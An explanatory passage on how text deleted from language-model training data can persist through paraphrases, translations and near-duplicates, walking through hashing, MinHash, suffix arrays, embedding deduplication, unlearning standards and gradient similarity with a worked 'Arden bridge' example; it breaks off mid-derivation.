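# How removed training data leaks back through paraphrases and near-duplicates

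## What it means to remove something from training data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text, mostly from the web. Some of that text may contain a private person's details, the answers to a test that will later be used to measure the model, instructions for making something dangerous, or examples of conduct that no developer wants a model to copy. Developers therefore delete such material before training, or try to undo its effect afterwards. Most deletion relies on software that finds and removes texts that share words with a listed text. But the web has many rewrites, translations and summaries, and any that remain may teach the model what the deleted text would have taught it.

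### How a model learns from text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it trains by predicting each token from the ones before it. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ the training program computes a loss,

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gave a high probability to the tokens that in fact came next. From the loss the program works out a gradient: the direction and size of the change that this text calls for in the model's parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers behind its predictions. It makes a small change of that kind and moves on to more text.

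The training signal of an example is the change it makes to a model's parameters, and so to the model's knowledge and behavior. For example, a model that has never seen the sentence "The Arden bridge closed on 4 May because of a cracked bearing" might predict "beam" or "pipe" after "cracked". One training step on the sentence makes "bearing" slightly more likely in that position, and repeated steps make it very likely.

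Nobody can find and remove the change that a single example made to a model's parameters during training. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a model with a database, where an administrator can locate an entry and delete it. The cleanest way to measure an example's effect is to train a second model without it and compare the two. This difference is called the leave-one-out effect. Retraining a large model once per example would take far too much compute, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients, as *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains. In the simplest version, an example counts as influential for a query if training on either one would change the parameters in similar ways.

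Even an exact leave-one-out comparison can mislead. Sindlinger and colleagues note that its result varies with the randomness of training and that it tends to miss the effects of groups of examples. These group effects matter a great deal for reworded text. If a corpus holds ten versions of the Arden sentence, dropping any one may change almost nothing, so each will look unimportant.

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Membership inference means guessing from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. Precision and recall measure how well a filter works. If a filter flags 100 documents and 80 of them should be flagged, its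 precision is 80%. If the corpus contains 160 documents that should be flagged, its recall is 50%.

### One sentence and six variants

Suppose a developer wants the Arden sentence gone. The corpus may also contain any of these:

| Variant | Text in the corpus | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The Arden bridge closed on 4 May because of a cracked bearing. | Exact duplicate |
| One word changed | The Arden bridge shut on 4 May because of a cracked bearing. | Fuzzy duplicate |
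| Paraphrase | A fractured bearing forced engineers to stop traffic over the bridge at Arden on the fourth of May. | Semantic duplicate |
| Translation | Die Arden-Brücke ist seit dem 4. Mai wegen eines gerissenen Lagers gesperrt. | Semantic duplicate |
| Question and answer | When did the Arden bridge close, and why? On 4 May, after a bearing cracked. | Semantic duplicate |
| Two documents | (a) The Arden bridge carries Mill Road across the river. (b) Inspectors closed the Mill Road crossing on 4 May after finding a cracked bearing. | Neither is a duplicate alone |

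An exact duplicate is identical to the original apart from formatting. A fuzzy duplicate shares most of the original's tokens, with some replaced, inserted or reordered. A semantic duplicate has the same content in different words. Studies draw these boundaries differently. A representational near-duplicate is an example whose embeddings, gradients or internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) are close to those of another example, even if the two texts look nothing alike.

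Deciding how far down this table to search is a practical problem. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, imagines a writer who sues a developer, receives ten trillion tokens of training data and has to find out whether an article is in them. A search for shared runs of words misses paraphrases and translations, and comparing embeddings takes too much computation at that scale.

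Text with the same content may not have the same effect on a model, though, and the lower rows of the table are the least certain. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training an English model on Persian text and tested whether it could recall 500 facts in Persian. When they deleted every Persian sentence that named a fact's subject, the model could not recall in Persian a large majority of the facts it had learned in English. So a model trained on a German report about the bridge might recall the closure mainly when questioned in German. The model in the study was small, with 572 million parameters. English and Persian also share neither a script nor much vocabulary, so facts may leak more between closer languages.

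The evidence is mixed on whether models can combine information scattered across documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned (trained further after it was finished) only on distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337". The model could then name the city as Paris and answer questions about its food, although no training document identified it. That took about 5,000 examples per city, and smaller models were unreliable on complex patterns. The Mill Road pair is a different task because the model must link two facts through an intermediate entity, the crossing. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested such chains with a synthetic corpus. A standard transformer, the usual architecture for language models, answered almost no questions whose intermediate entity had never appeared in a chained training example.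 These experiments tested what models can do without writing out their reasoning. A model that writes it out could recall the two Mill Road facts one at a time and join them.

### Where removal happens

Deduplication removes repeated texts from a corpus, leaving one copy of each. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found a single 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. Models trained on deduplicated data emitted memorized text ten times less often. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that deduplication reduces memorization. It suggested that some repetition survives because a method that must run over hundreds of gigabytes uses only one definition of a duplicate, and so misses text that other valid definitions would catch. Deduplication was never meant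 to erase content, and a corpus with one Arden sentence instead of fifty still contains the news of the closure.

Decontamination removes training items that match a test's questions, so that the score reflects ability rather than recall. Lee and colleagues report that GPT-3's developers filtered out training examples that shared a 13-gram, a run of 13 consecutive tokens or words, with any evaluation example. If a test asks why the Arden bridge closed, the question-and-answer variant is an obvious item to delete, but the paraphrase also contains the answer.

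In topic filtering, developers discard material on a subject before training, whether or not it matches a particular text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes the usual steps: label the corpus with a classifier, remove material relevant to the unwanted ability, train models on the rest and test them. The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology. They also found that models can learn from short passages inside otherwise harmless documents, so a document-level filter has to discard much harmless text to reach the same recall as a token-level one.

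*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied whether writing about AI shapes a model's own conduct. It used keyword rules to remove nearly all negative portrayals of AI from the pretraining data, and accepted low precision in exchange for high recall. The rules flagged 9.30% of the data. Anyone filtering for Arden would face the same trade-off, because a rule broad enough to catch the paraphrase and the German report would also remove a lot of unrelated local news.

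Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on chosen data, the forget set, while keeping the effect of other data, the retain set. In practice, the word also covers methods that only make certain outputs less likely and leave the influence of the data in place. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, describes such suppression as a pragmatic alternative, because true removal is hard to scale and guarantee.

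### What the developer wants gone

The aim may be to remove only the wording of a text. For example, a newspaper may object to a model reproducing its report on the Arden bridge but not to the model stating that the bridge closed. In that case, the main concern is exact and fuzzy duplicates of the report.

A fact or a skill is harder to isolate, since a model might learn it from any of the six variants. In their Persian experiments, Oji and colleagues first deleted only the sentences in which a fact's subject and object appeared together, which removed 0.61% of the tokens. That did not eliminate the signal, so they then deleted every sentence naming the subject. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on pretraining itself. They edited the documents that seemed relevant to a fact, then repeated that stretch of training. Their results support a link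 between co-occurrence and learning, but existing methods for finding relevant documents did not fully explain what the model knew.

For the bridge, the narrow deletion would remove sentences that mention both "Arden bridge" and "cracked bearing". The broad one would remove every sentence that names the Arden bridge, including those about its age and architect. Neither would remove the inspectors' report on the Mill Road crossing.

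A model may learn a behavioural trait that no sentence in its training data states. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on two-way choices that always favoured the risky option. Some of the models could then report the habit, with answers such as "I am risky". Likewise, a model trained on thousands of news reports that tend to blame maintenance crews might learn to blame them for every accident. If the Arden report were one of those reports, deleting it would make no noticeable difference.

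Whether deleting the matching texts is enough to remove each target depends on what counts as removed.

### Two standards of success

By the retraining standard, removal succeeds when the model matches one trained from scratch without the deleted data. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, define machine unlearning in this way. Write D for the training data, S for the forget set and A for the training procedure. The retraining baseline is then A(D∖S), and since training involves chance, it is a distribution over models and not a single model. A common formal version, which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take from earlier work, requires for every set R of possible models that

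Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ R] + δ,

and the same with the two probabilities exchanged. Here U is the model after unlearning, and small values of ε and δ mean that the two distributions are hard to tell apart.

Under the ability standard, removal succeeds when the model can no longer recite the sentence, explain the closure, or show the habit. Triantafillou and colleagues define a similar standard precisely. In their notation, S-full is every example of a concept in the data, including those that nobody put in the forget set, and the model should match A(D∖S-full), the model trained without any of those examples. They call this goal "unlearning" and the narrower goal, which covers only the forget set, "untraining". Researchers disagree about which goal unlearning methods should meet.

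The Arden sentence shows how much the standards can differ. Suppose the corpus holds the original and all six variants, and the developer deletes the original and its exact copy, then retrains from scratch. The new model meets the retraining standard because it is the baseline for that standard. But if a user asks why the bridge closed, the model may well answer that a bearing cracked, having learned this from the paraphrase or the question and answer.

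Suppose the old model gives the right reason 95% of the time, the retrained model 93%, and a model that never saw any version of the texts 2%. The deleted texts account for only two percentage points, and the retraining standard requires removing only those. The ability standard requires removing the other 91 as well. The two-point gap corresponds to what Triantafillou and colleagues, following the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, define as an example's memorization score: the probability of a correct prediction with the example in the training data, minus the probability without it. When the score is near zero, the retraining standard calls for leaving the model unchanged.

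Bogen and colleagues point to CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed, in-copyright images of Mickey Mouse, yet the prompt "Mickey Mouse" produces a recognizable one because the data included people's own holiday photographs of the character. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted memorized sequences from a corpus and retrained language models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences exactly.

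Some work treats the two standards as one. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts unlearning as successful when the model behaves like a retrained one, which it equates with giving uninformative answers about the forget set. The two are equivalent only if nothing else in the corpus teaches the same content. Membership inference results can be misread in a similar way. A test may find no sign that the original Arden sentence was in the training data, which is good evidence of removal under the retraining standard, but the model can still explain the closure.

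A model's outputs can also suggest that data has been removed when the model still retains its influence. A filter that blocks every answer about Arden would satisfy someone who checks only outputs, even though the model behind it has not changed. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which a model's outputs suggest successful forgetting, but information about the forget set can still be recovered from its internal representations, which differ from those of retrained models.

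A developer also cannot always tell from the model and the forget set alone what the retraining standard requires. Radić and colleagues show that, for some learning methods, different datasets can produce the same trained model but very different models when retrained without the same examples. For instance, the Arden sentence may be the only report of the closure in one corpus and one of dozens in another. A model correctly retrained without that sentence would contain no information about the closure in the first case but plenty in the second.

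## How matching methods decide that two texts are the same

Before a developer can delete the Arden sentence and its variants, software has to find them. Every matching method turns each text into something easier to compare, such as a short code, a set of phrases or a list of numbers, and then applies a rule to decide which texts match. A corpus of ten billion documents contains about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, too many to compare, so much of the engineering goes into choosing which pairs to compare. If a method never compares two texts, both stay in the corpus, however alike they are.

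### Hashing whole documents

A hash function computes a short code from a text of any length. SHA-256, a common one, produces a 256-bit code. Identical texts always get the same code, and different texts almost never do. To remove duplicates, a program computes a code for every document and keeps one document per code. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this method in *CuraWeb* to reduce 184.9 billion web documents to 41.4 billion while building a training corpus at the Chinese company Meituan.

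Changing a single character produces an unrelated code, so the codes for the "closed" and "shut" versions of the Arden sentence don't show that the texts are nearly the same. An extra space can also hide a copy, so developers often remove spacing and punctuation and lowercase the text before hashing. They can also hash only part of each document. The RealNews developers hashed the first 100 characters of each article in their news corpus, but Lee and colleagues still found near-duplicates for 13.63% of its training articles. News sites often print the same agency story with slightly different openings.

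### Shared runs of text

Lee and colleagues used a suffix array to find repeated passages. The program joins all the documents into one sequence and sorts the positions in it alphabetically by the text that starts at each one. For the word "banana", the order is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana", so the array is 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Copies of a passage start with the same text, so they end up next to each other in the list, and the program can find them all in one pass by comparing neighbours.

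When two documents shared a run of at least 50 tokens, Lee and colleagues deleted that run from one of them. Shared runs of fewer than 10 tokens are common in ordinary language. A manual check of 25-token matches found no false ones, and they doubled that length to be cautious. In C4, the repeated runs made up 7.18% of the training tokens. The method can't detect a copied passage shorter than 50 tokens. The Arden sentence has 12 words, so the method would miss even an exact copy unless the sentences around it were copied too.

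Decontamination usually relies on shorter runs because test questions can be short. The program stores every n-gram of the test in a lookup table, then slides a window of the same length along the training data. In the definition that Liu and colleagues use, a text x counts as a member of a dataset D if, for at least one document d in D,

n-grams(x) ∩ n-grams(d) ≠ ∅.

Developers require overlaps of different lengths. GPT-3's rule used 13-grams, and Liu and colleagues list overlaps of 50 characters for GPT-4 and 8 tokens for Llama 3. The Arden sentence has only 12 words, so a 13-word rule misses even an exact copy. It has 62 characters, so a 50-character rule catches the copy. When "shut" replaces "closed", the longest unchanged run is "on 4 May because of a cracked bearing", which is 39 characters including the space before it and the full stop. That is too short for the 50-character rule,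 but it is eight words long, so an 8-gram rule catches the reworded sentence. The 8-gram rule would also flag a report that some other bridge closed "on 4 May because of a cracked bearing".

### Jaccard similarity and MinHash

A shared-run rule needs one intact stretch of text. Jaccard similarity instead compares all the n-grams in two texts. If A and B are their sets of n-grams, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

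the number of n-grams in both sets divided by the number in either. The Arden sentence contains eight five-word n-grams, and replacing "closed" with "shut" changes four of them. The two versions share 4 out of 12 distinct n-grams, a similarity of 0.33. In a 400-word article the same replacement would change at most five n-grams out of 396, and the similarity would be about 0.98. Short texts therefore fall below a threshold after very small edits.

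MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity J of two documents' n-gram sets, A and B, without storing the full sets. It puts all possible n-grams in a random order and records, for each document, the first one in that order that the document contains. The probability that two documents record the same n-gram equals J, because each of the |A ∪ B| n-grams found in either document is equally likely to come first, and the two records agree only if that first n-gram belongs to both sets. Repeating this with 100 random orders, for example, gives each document a signature of 100 values, and the share of values that agree between two signatures estimates J. In practice, a hash function supplies each order. According to *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter on these methods, a signature of 1,000 bytes can replace a set of 200,000 bytes and usually gives the similarity to within a few percent.

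Comparing all pairs of signatures would still take too long. Locality-sensitive hashing divides each signature into b bands of r values. Two documents become a candidate pair if all r values agree in at least one band. For documents with similarity s, a given band agrees with probability s^r, so the probability of becoming candidates is

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

With b = 20 and r = 5, one band agrees with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328 for a pair with similarity 0.8. All 20 bands fail to agree with probability (1 − 0.328)²⁰ ≈ 0.0004, so the pair becomes a candidate with probability of about 0.9996. At a similarity of 0.3, one band agrees with probability 0.0024, and the pair becomes a candidate with probability of about 0.05. For the "closed" and "shut" sentences, which have a similarity of 0.33, that probability is about 0.08.

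Using more bands with more values in each makes the cutoff sharper. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 values, which requires 9,000 hash values per document instead of 100 (their formula swaps the letters b and r).

| Jaccard similarity | P with 20 bands of 5 | P with 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | Practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.0004 |
| 0.7 | 0.975 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.995 |

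A slower check then goes through the candidates. Lee and colleagues required an actual Jaccard similarity above 0.8 and then an edit similarity above 0.8, where

EditSim(x, y) = 1 − EditDistance(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|).

Edit distance is the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Counted in words, the "shut" sentence has an edit similarity of 1 − 1/12 ≈ 0.92, which would pass easily, but its low Jaccard similarity eliminates it first.

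The largest group of near-duplicates that Lee and colleagues found in C4 had 250,933 members. Much of the near-duplicate text in C4 was computer-generated and identical except for the names of places, products or dates. After one pass through the training data, the share of generated tokens that belonged to 50-token runs copied from that data fell from 1.9% to 0.19% with MinHash deduplication and to 0.14% with suffix arrays. Yet when prompted with the start of a passage, models trained on the deduplicated data still copied the rest more often if the passage had duplicates in the original corpus than if it was unique.

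Most fuzzy deduplication systems still follow this MinHash workflow, according to *FOLD* (2026). It also describes two alternatives, a family of older database methods and a newer index in the Milvus database, which search for candidates differently but also verify them by Jaccard similarity.

### Why a thorough paraphrase scores near zero

The Arden paraphrase contains eight of the original's twelve words: "the", "Arden", "bridge", "on", "May", "of", "a" and "bearing". But the two sentences share no two-word n-gram, so their Jaccard similarity is zero for word n-grams of any length above 1. Using seven-character n-grams instead raises the similarity to about 0.05, because the sentences share fragments such as "bearing" and "bridge". With 20 bands of 5, a pair at 0.05 has roughly six chances in a million of becoming a candidate.

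Shorter n-grams do not solve the problem. Comparing single words gives the paraphrase a score of 0.38, but it also raises the scores of unrelated texts. *Finding Similar Items* warns that when the pieces are too short, most documents contain most of them, and notes that the method measures shared characters, not shared meaning. The sentence "The Arden bridge never closed on 4 May because of a cracked bearing" contradicts the original but scores 0.42 on five-word n-grams. The "shut" version, which means the same as the original, scores lower, and the paraphrase scores far lower.

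### Whole documents and passages

Hashing and MinHash, as described so far, compare entire documents and keep or remove each one as a unit. Suffix arrays work at the passage level and can cut a repeated run of text out of a document while leaving the rest. Suppose two 1,000-word pages share only one 60-word paragraph. They have 56 five-word n-grams in common out of 1,936, a similarity of 0.03, so a document-level method keeps both pages, including both copies of the paragraph. If a long history of the Arden bridge quoted the newspaper's report in full, the quotation would survive for the same reason.

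*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes deduplicating 38.7 billion web documents. Removing exact copies by hashing left 12.8 billion, and MinHash reduced that to 9.8 billion. To avoid comparing the whole corpus at once, the developers ran MinHash separately on 32 parts, so it would miss near-copies in different parts. Finally, they searched for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes and removed repeats, keeping at least one occurrence of each passage. This removed 14% of the remaining text but only about 1% of the documents. Much of the removed text was boilerplate such as page headers and footers. The Arden sentence, at 62 characters, is far too short for this search to catch.

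Cutting passages out of documents can also cause harm. Lee and colleagues point out that attributions often repeat across documents, so a method that removes repeated passages may delete an attribution but leave the text it applies to.

### Embeddings and SemDeDup

Embedding search compares meaning more directly. It treats two texts as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings reaches a threshold. This could in principle match the Arden paraphrase, which shares no phrases with the original.

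Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, made the approach practical for very large datasets. Their method has four steps:

1. A pretrained model computes an embedding for each item.
2. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k clusters, placing each one with the nearest cluster centre.
3. Within each cluster, the program computes the cosine similarity of every pair and marks those with a similarity of at least 1 − ε as duplicates.
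4. From each group of duplicates it keeps the item least similar to the cluster centre and removes the others. Keeping a random item worked about as well.

Sorting n items into k clusters and comparing only items in the same cluster reduces the number of comparisons from about n² to about n²/k. For a collection of 440 million images and 50,000 clusters, this cut the number from about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ to 4.6 × 10¹². However, it misses duplicates that are in different clusters.

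On that image collection, Abbas and colleagues removed half the data and lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on a standard image-recognition test. The gains for text were smaller. Abbas and colleagues embedded documents from C4 with a small language model, OPT, and found that a model trained on 80% of the corpus performed as well as one trained on the 96.1% that MinHash deduplication kept. At strict thresholds, the method found templated pages that differed by a name or a place. At looser thresholds, it also removed many advertisements for Nike shoes that covered the same subject but were not copies. A threshold loose enough to catch every Arden paraphrase might also remove reports about other bridges.

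SemDeDup keeps one item from each group, so a developer who wanted to delete the Arden story would instead have to use the same embeddings to find and remove everything close to the original sentence.

No single method has replaced SemDeDup. NVIDIA's *Semantic Deduplication*, the guide to a current data-preparation tool, lists the same steps but advises against using general language models such as OPT for the embeddings and recommends models trained to embed sentences. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) applied the approach to video, using 10,000 clusters, and removed about 30% of the training data.

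Li and colleagues run MinHash first and embeddings second, and they object to deleting a document because of a single close match. Technical documents share a lot of terminology, so their embeddings tend to be similar, and in the team's tests the false positive rate was 37.5% even for pairs with a similarity of 0.99 or more. Each close neighbour instead adds points to a document's score: 8 for a similarity of at least 0.99, 7 for 0.98 to 0.99, and fewer below that. The program removes the document only if its total passes 10.

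This embedding stage reduced the corpus from 7.97 billion documents to 6.42 billion. The leftovers from MinHash that Li and colleagues describe are mainly templated pages, such as tax calculators for different places, and pages that a crawler had saved at different times. Their rule suits such large groups, but one neighbour can contribute at most 8 points, so an Arden report and a single paraphrase of it both stay in the corpus if they have no other close neighbours.

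### A language model as judge

A language model can also compare two texts directly, using a written criterion, and return a verdict or a score. A capable model can recognize that "the fourth of May" and "4 May" are the same date, and that "gesperrt" means closed. But running it on every pair in a corpus would take far too much compute, so another method has to select the candidates. If that method is MinHash, the Arden paraphrase will almost never reach the model.

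Whether two texts count as the same depends on the criterion. If the criterion is whether they report the same event, the original should match the paraphrase and the translation. For a developer who wants the fact gone, a better criterion is whether a reader of the second text could explain why the Arden bridge closed. This clearly also covers the question and answer.

Reflection, which released the open-weight model Beam, looks for training problems that overlap with its coding tests by comparing words and embeddings (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The embedding comparison can flag possible paraphrases. A language model then helps assess whether the solution to a training problem would also solve the test problem with only mechanical changes. Language-model judges are also useful for checking other methods. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o label pairs of documents at each level of cosine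 similarity from 0.90 to 1, then used the labels to choose an embedding model. Any systematic mistakes in the labels would have affected that choice.

### The six variants compared

The table shows how each method compares the Arden variants with the original sentence, treating each text as a separate document. The results down to the Jaccard similarity row come from counting. The last two rows show expected results, since the actual results depend on the model and on the threshold or criterion.

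| Method | Exact copy | One word changed | Paraphrase | Translation | Question and answer | Two documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-document hash | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Shared run of 50 tokens | Missed (too short) | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Shared run of 13 words | Missed (too short) | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
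| Shared run of 50 characters | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Shared run of 8 words | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| MinHash, then Jaccard of at least 0.8 on five-word n-grams | Caught (1.0) | Missed (0.33) | Missed (0) | Missed (0) | Missed (0) | Missed (0) |
| Embeddings with a cosine threshold | Caught | Probably caught | Caught if the threshold is loose enough | Needs a multilingual model | Uncertain | Probably missed |
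| Language model judge, if it receives the pair | Caught | Caught | Probably caught | Probably caught | Depends on the criterion | Needs both documents at once |

Longer texts would change the results in the first two columns. If a website had copied the newspaper's entire report and replaced one word, MinHash would almost certainly detect the copy, and a suffix array would find the long identical passages on either side of the change. Every method based on shared text would still miss the paraphrase and the translation, whatever their length, as long as the rewording was equally thorough throughout.

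The two Mill Road documents are the hardest case, because a judge that compares each one separately with the original cannot tell that the crossing and the bridge are the same structure.

### A production pipeline in 2026

For Beam's pretraining data, Reflection combined several of these methods. The pipeline first hashes documents to remove exact copies. It then uses MinHash on token n-grams as a fast filter to find candidate pairs, and an edit-distance check to determine which pairs match. Unlike Jaccard similarity, edit distance accounts for token order across the whole text. From each matching pair, the pipeline removes the document ranked lower based on source and quality. It sometimes skips the edit-distance check for very long documents and highly repetitive groups to save time.

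The company designed the process for speed and high recall and accepted that it would wrongly remove some documents. Fuzzy deduplication cut the company's web data from 111.0 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion.

A separate step removes test material. For each test item, the program computes

C = |13-grams(item) ∩ 13-grams(document)| / |13-grams(item)|

and deletes the training document if C is at least 0.3. The denominator counts only the test item's n-grams, so a question buried in a long web page scores as high as the same question on its own. This avoids the dilution that makes Jaccard similarity miss quoted passages.

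A 40-token question, for example, contains twenty-eight 13-grams. A document must contain at least nine of them to reach 30%, and one intact run of 21 tokens provides that many. Replacing one token in the middle of the question leaves more than half of the 13-grams intact, so the rule still flags the document. But replacing the 13th, 26th and 39th tokens leaves no intact run of 13, and C falls to zero.

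For the tasks used in later training, Reflection compares sets of seven-character runs with MinHash and then calculates the exact Jaccard similarity. Two samples count as duplicates at 0.95, or at 0.80 if either comes from a test. The "closed" and "shut" sentences score 0.67, so both would remain. Reflection acknowledges that paraphrases, translations and short questions inside much longer documents can also score low. It calls the procedure a "practical but imperfect control" on repetition and contamination.

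## Why a reworded text can train a model in the same way

Two texts with different wording can change a model in similar ways during training. The Arden sentence and its paraphrase share no two-word phrase, but training on either makes a model more likely to give a broken bearing as the reason for the closure. Researchers measure how similar two such changes are by comparing the texts' gradients, which show how training on each text would change the model's parameters. Comparing the texts' words or embeddings does not show this directly. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared gradients in models of different sizes and found that texts with the same meaning call for increasingly similar parameter changes as models become more capable.

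### Comparing the gradients of two texts

Suppose a model trains for one small step on a text x, and write g(x) for the gradient of its loss on x. The loss on a second text y then falls by about

η g(x)·g(y),

where η sets the size of the step. If the two gradients point the same way, a step on x improves the prediction of y. If they are perpendicular, the step makes no difference to y, and if they point in opposite directions, y becomes harder to predict. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, explain that some influence estimates use exactly this product. Cosine similarity leaves out the lengths of the two gradients and compares only their direction.

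Kazdan and colleagues took 1,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a deduplicated collection of educational web pages, and cut each to at most 2,000 tokens. They made six altered versions of every document. Three were surface edits that replaced about 5% of the characters, deleted about 5% of the words, or capitalized every other letter. The other three were machine translations into Chinese, French and German. For each model, they computed the gradient over all its parameters for every original and altered version, then measured the cosine similarity between each original's gradient and those of its altered versions. They used random pairs of unrelated English documents as a baseline, since training on any two English texts changes a model in some of the same ways.

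In the weaker models, several kinds of altered version were no closer to their originals than unrelated English pages were, and some were further away. Language and capitalization affected closeness more than content did. In such a model, the German report on the Arden closure could be further from the English sentence than an English soup recipe is. In the more capable models, the altered versions were consistently closer to their originals than unrelated pages were.

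The same change happens within a single training run. Kazdan and colleagues calculated how often an altered version's gradient was more similar to the original's than an unrelated document's was. The figure was near 50% early in training, no better than guessing, and rose as training went on. Larger models reached any given level in fewer steps. A developer who tests a filter on a small model may therefore underestimate what a large model would learn from the remaining translations.

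Hinterleitner and colleagues tested paraphrases, which were not among the six alterations, on a fine-tuned model with 1.2 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o mini reword 988 prompts and answers from the model's fine-tuning data, and compared the gradient of each reworded pair with those of five candidates. The candidates were the original and the four other training examples that shared the most vocabulary with the paraphrase. The original had the most similar gradient 99.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This shows that a paraphrase's gradient is usually closer to its original's than to those of a few other texts, but not how close it is.

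Evidence from models' internal representations also suggests that translations are a fair stand-in for paraphrases. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), which compares these representations rather than gradients, reports that the similarity between English sentences and their translations closely follows the pattern for English paraphrases, though the similarity is slightly lower for paraphrases.

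Hinterleitner and colleagues also ran a version of their test that used a paraphrase only for the prompt and had the model write a new answer. The success rate dropped to 21.8%, barely above chance. Evidently, two answers to the same question can train a model quite differently. The question-and-answer variant of the Arden sentence can probably substitute for the original because its answer contains the same facts, but a vague reply to the same question might teach a model nothing about the bearing.

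### Meaning and wording

To describe this pattern, Kazdan and colleagues split the gradient of a document x with meaning z into three parts:

g(x) = μ + δ_z + ξ_x.

The global part, μ, is the average change across documents. The meaning part, δ_z, is shared by every text with the meaning z, whatever its wording or language. The surface part, ξ_x, is specific to the text x. For the Arden sentence, δ_z would include the change that links the closure to the bearing, and ξ_x would include the change that makes the exact words "because of a cracked" more likely after "on 4 May".

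The share of the gradient that comes from meaning, once μ is subtracted, is

ρ = E‖δ_z‖² / E‖g(x) − μ‖²,

where E stands for an average over documents. ρ runs from 0, where only the wording counts, to 1, where only the meaning does. If the surface parts of two variants have nothing to do with each other, they cancel out on average when the gradients are multiplied, and only the shared δ_z contributes. The expected cosine similarity of the two variants is then about ρ. For the "closed" and "shut" versions of the Arden sentence, this assumption fails. They share eleven of their twelve words, so their surface parts overlap and their similarity should be higher than ρ.

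Kazdan and colleagues call two texts ε-effective duplicates for a given model if the cosine similarity of their gradients is at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the similarity must be at least 0.9. The definition depends on the model as well as the texts, so an English page and its translation can be distinct for a small model and duplicates for a large one. The standard is also demanding, since at ρ = 0.5 a typical pair of paraphrases would fall far short of 0.9, even though half of each gradient, measured by squared length, would come from their shared meaning.

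Real paraphrases rarely have exactly the same meaning. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) criticizes the assumption that a language model should give two paraphrases similar probabilities, because they can contain different amounts of information. For example, the Arden paraphrase mentions engineers, but the original doesn't.

### How much a redundant corpus teaches

If many documents repeat the same meanings, a model gets less out of them than their number suggests. Kazdan and colleagues estimate the effective sample size, the number of unrelated documents that would provide as much independent signal, as

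n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K),

where n is the number of documents and K the number of distinct meanings, all equally common. The formula comes from counting pairs. Any document shares its meaning with each of the other n − 1 with probability 1/K, and each pair that shares a meaning has gradients that overlap by ρ.

If 1,000 documents have 100 meanings among them and ρ = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 0.5 × 999/100 = 5.995, so the documents count as about 167. They would count as about 500 in a weaker model with ρ = 0.1, and as about 100 in a stronger one with ρ = 0.9. Adding more documents with the same meanings helps less and less. With ρ = 0.5, 10,000 documents count as only 196, and no number of documents can count as more than K/ρ = 200.

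Some meanings are more common than others in a real corpus, so K becomes 1/Σw², where w is the share of documents with each meaning. If half of the documents reported one story and fifty other stories made up 1% each, K would be about 3.9 rather than 51.

Kazdan and colleagues are concerned with wasted training, in which a developer pays to process 1,000 documents and gets the benefit of 167. Because of the same redundancy, when a developer deletes a document to remove its influence, the remaining documents can make up for it.

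### What remains after deleting one variant

Kazdan and colleagues do not study deletion, so the arithmetic below is an inference from their model and not one of their results. Suppose a corpus contains m versions of the Arden report, each with its own wording. Leaving out the global part, their gradients add up to

mδ_z + ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξ_m.

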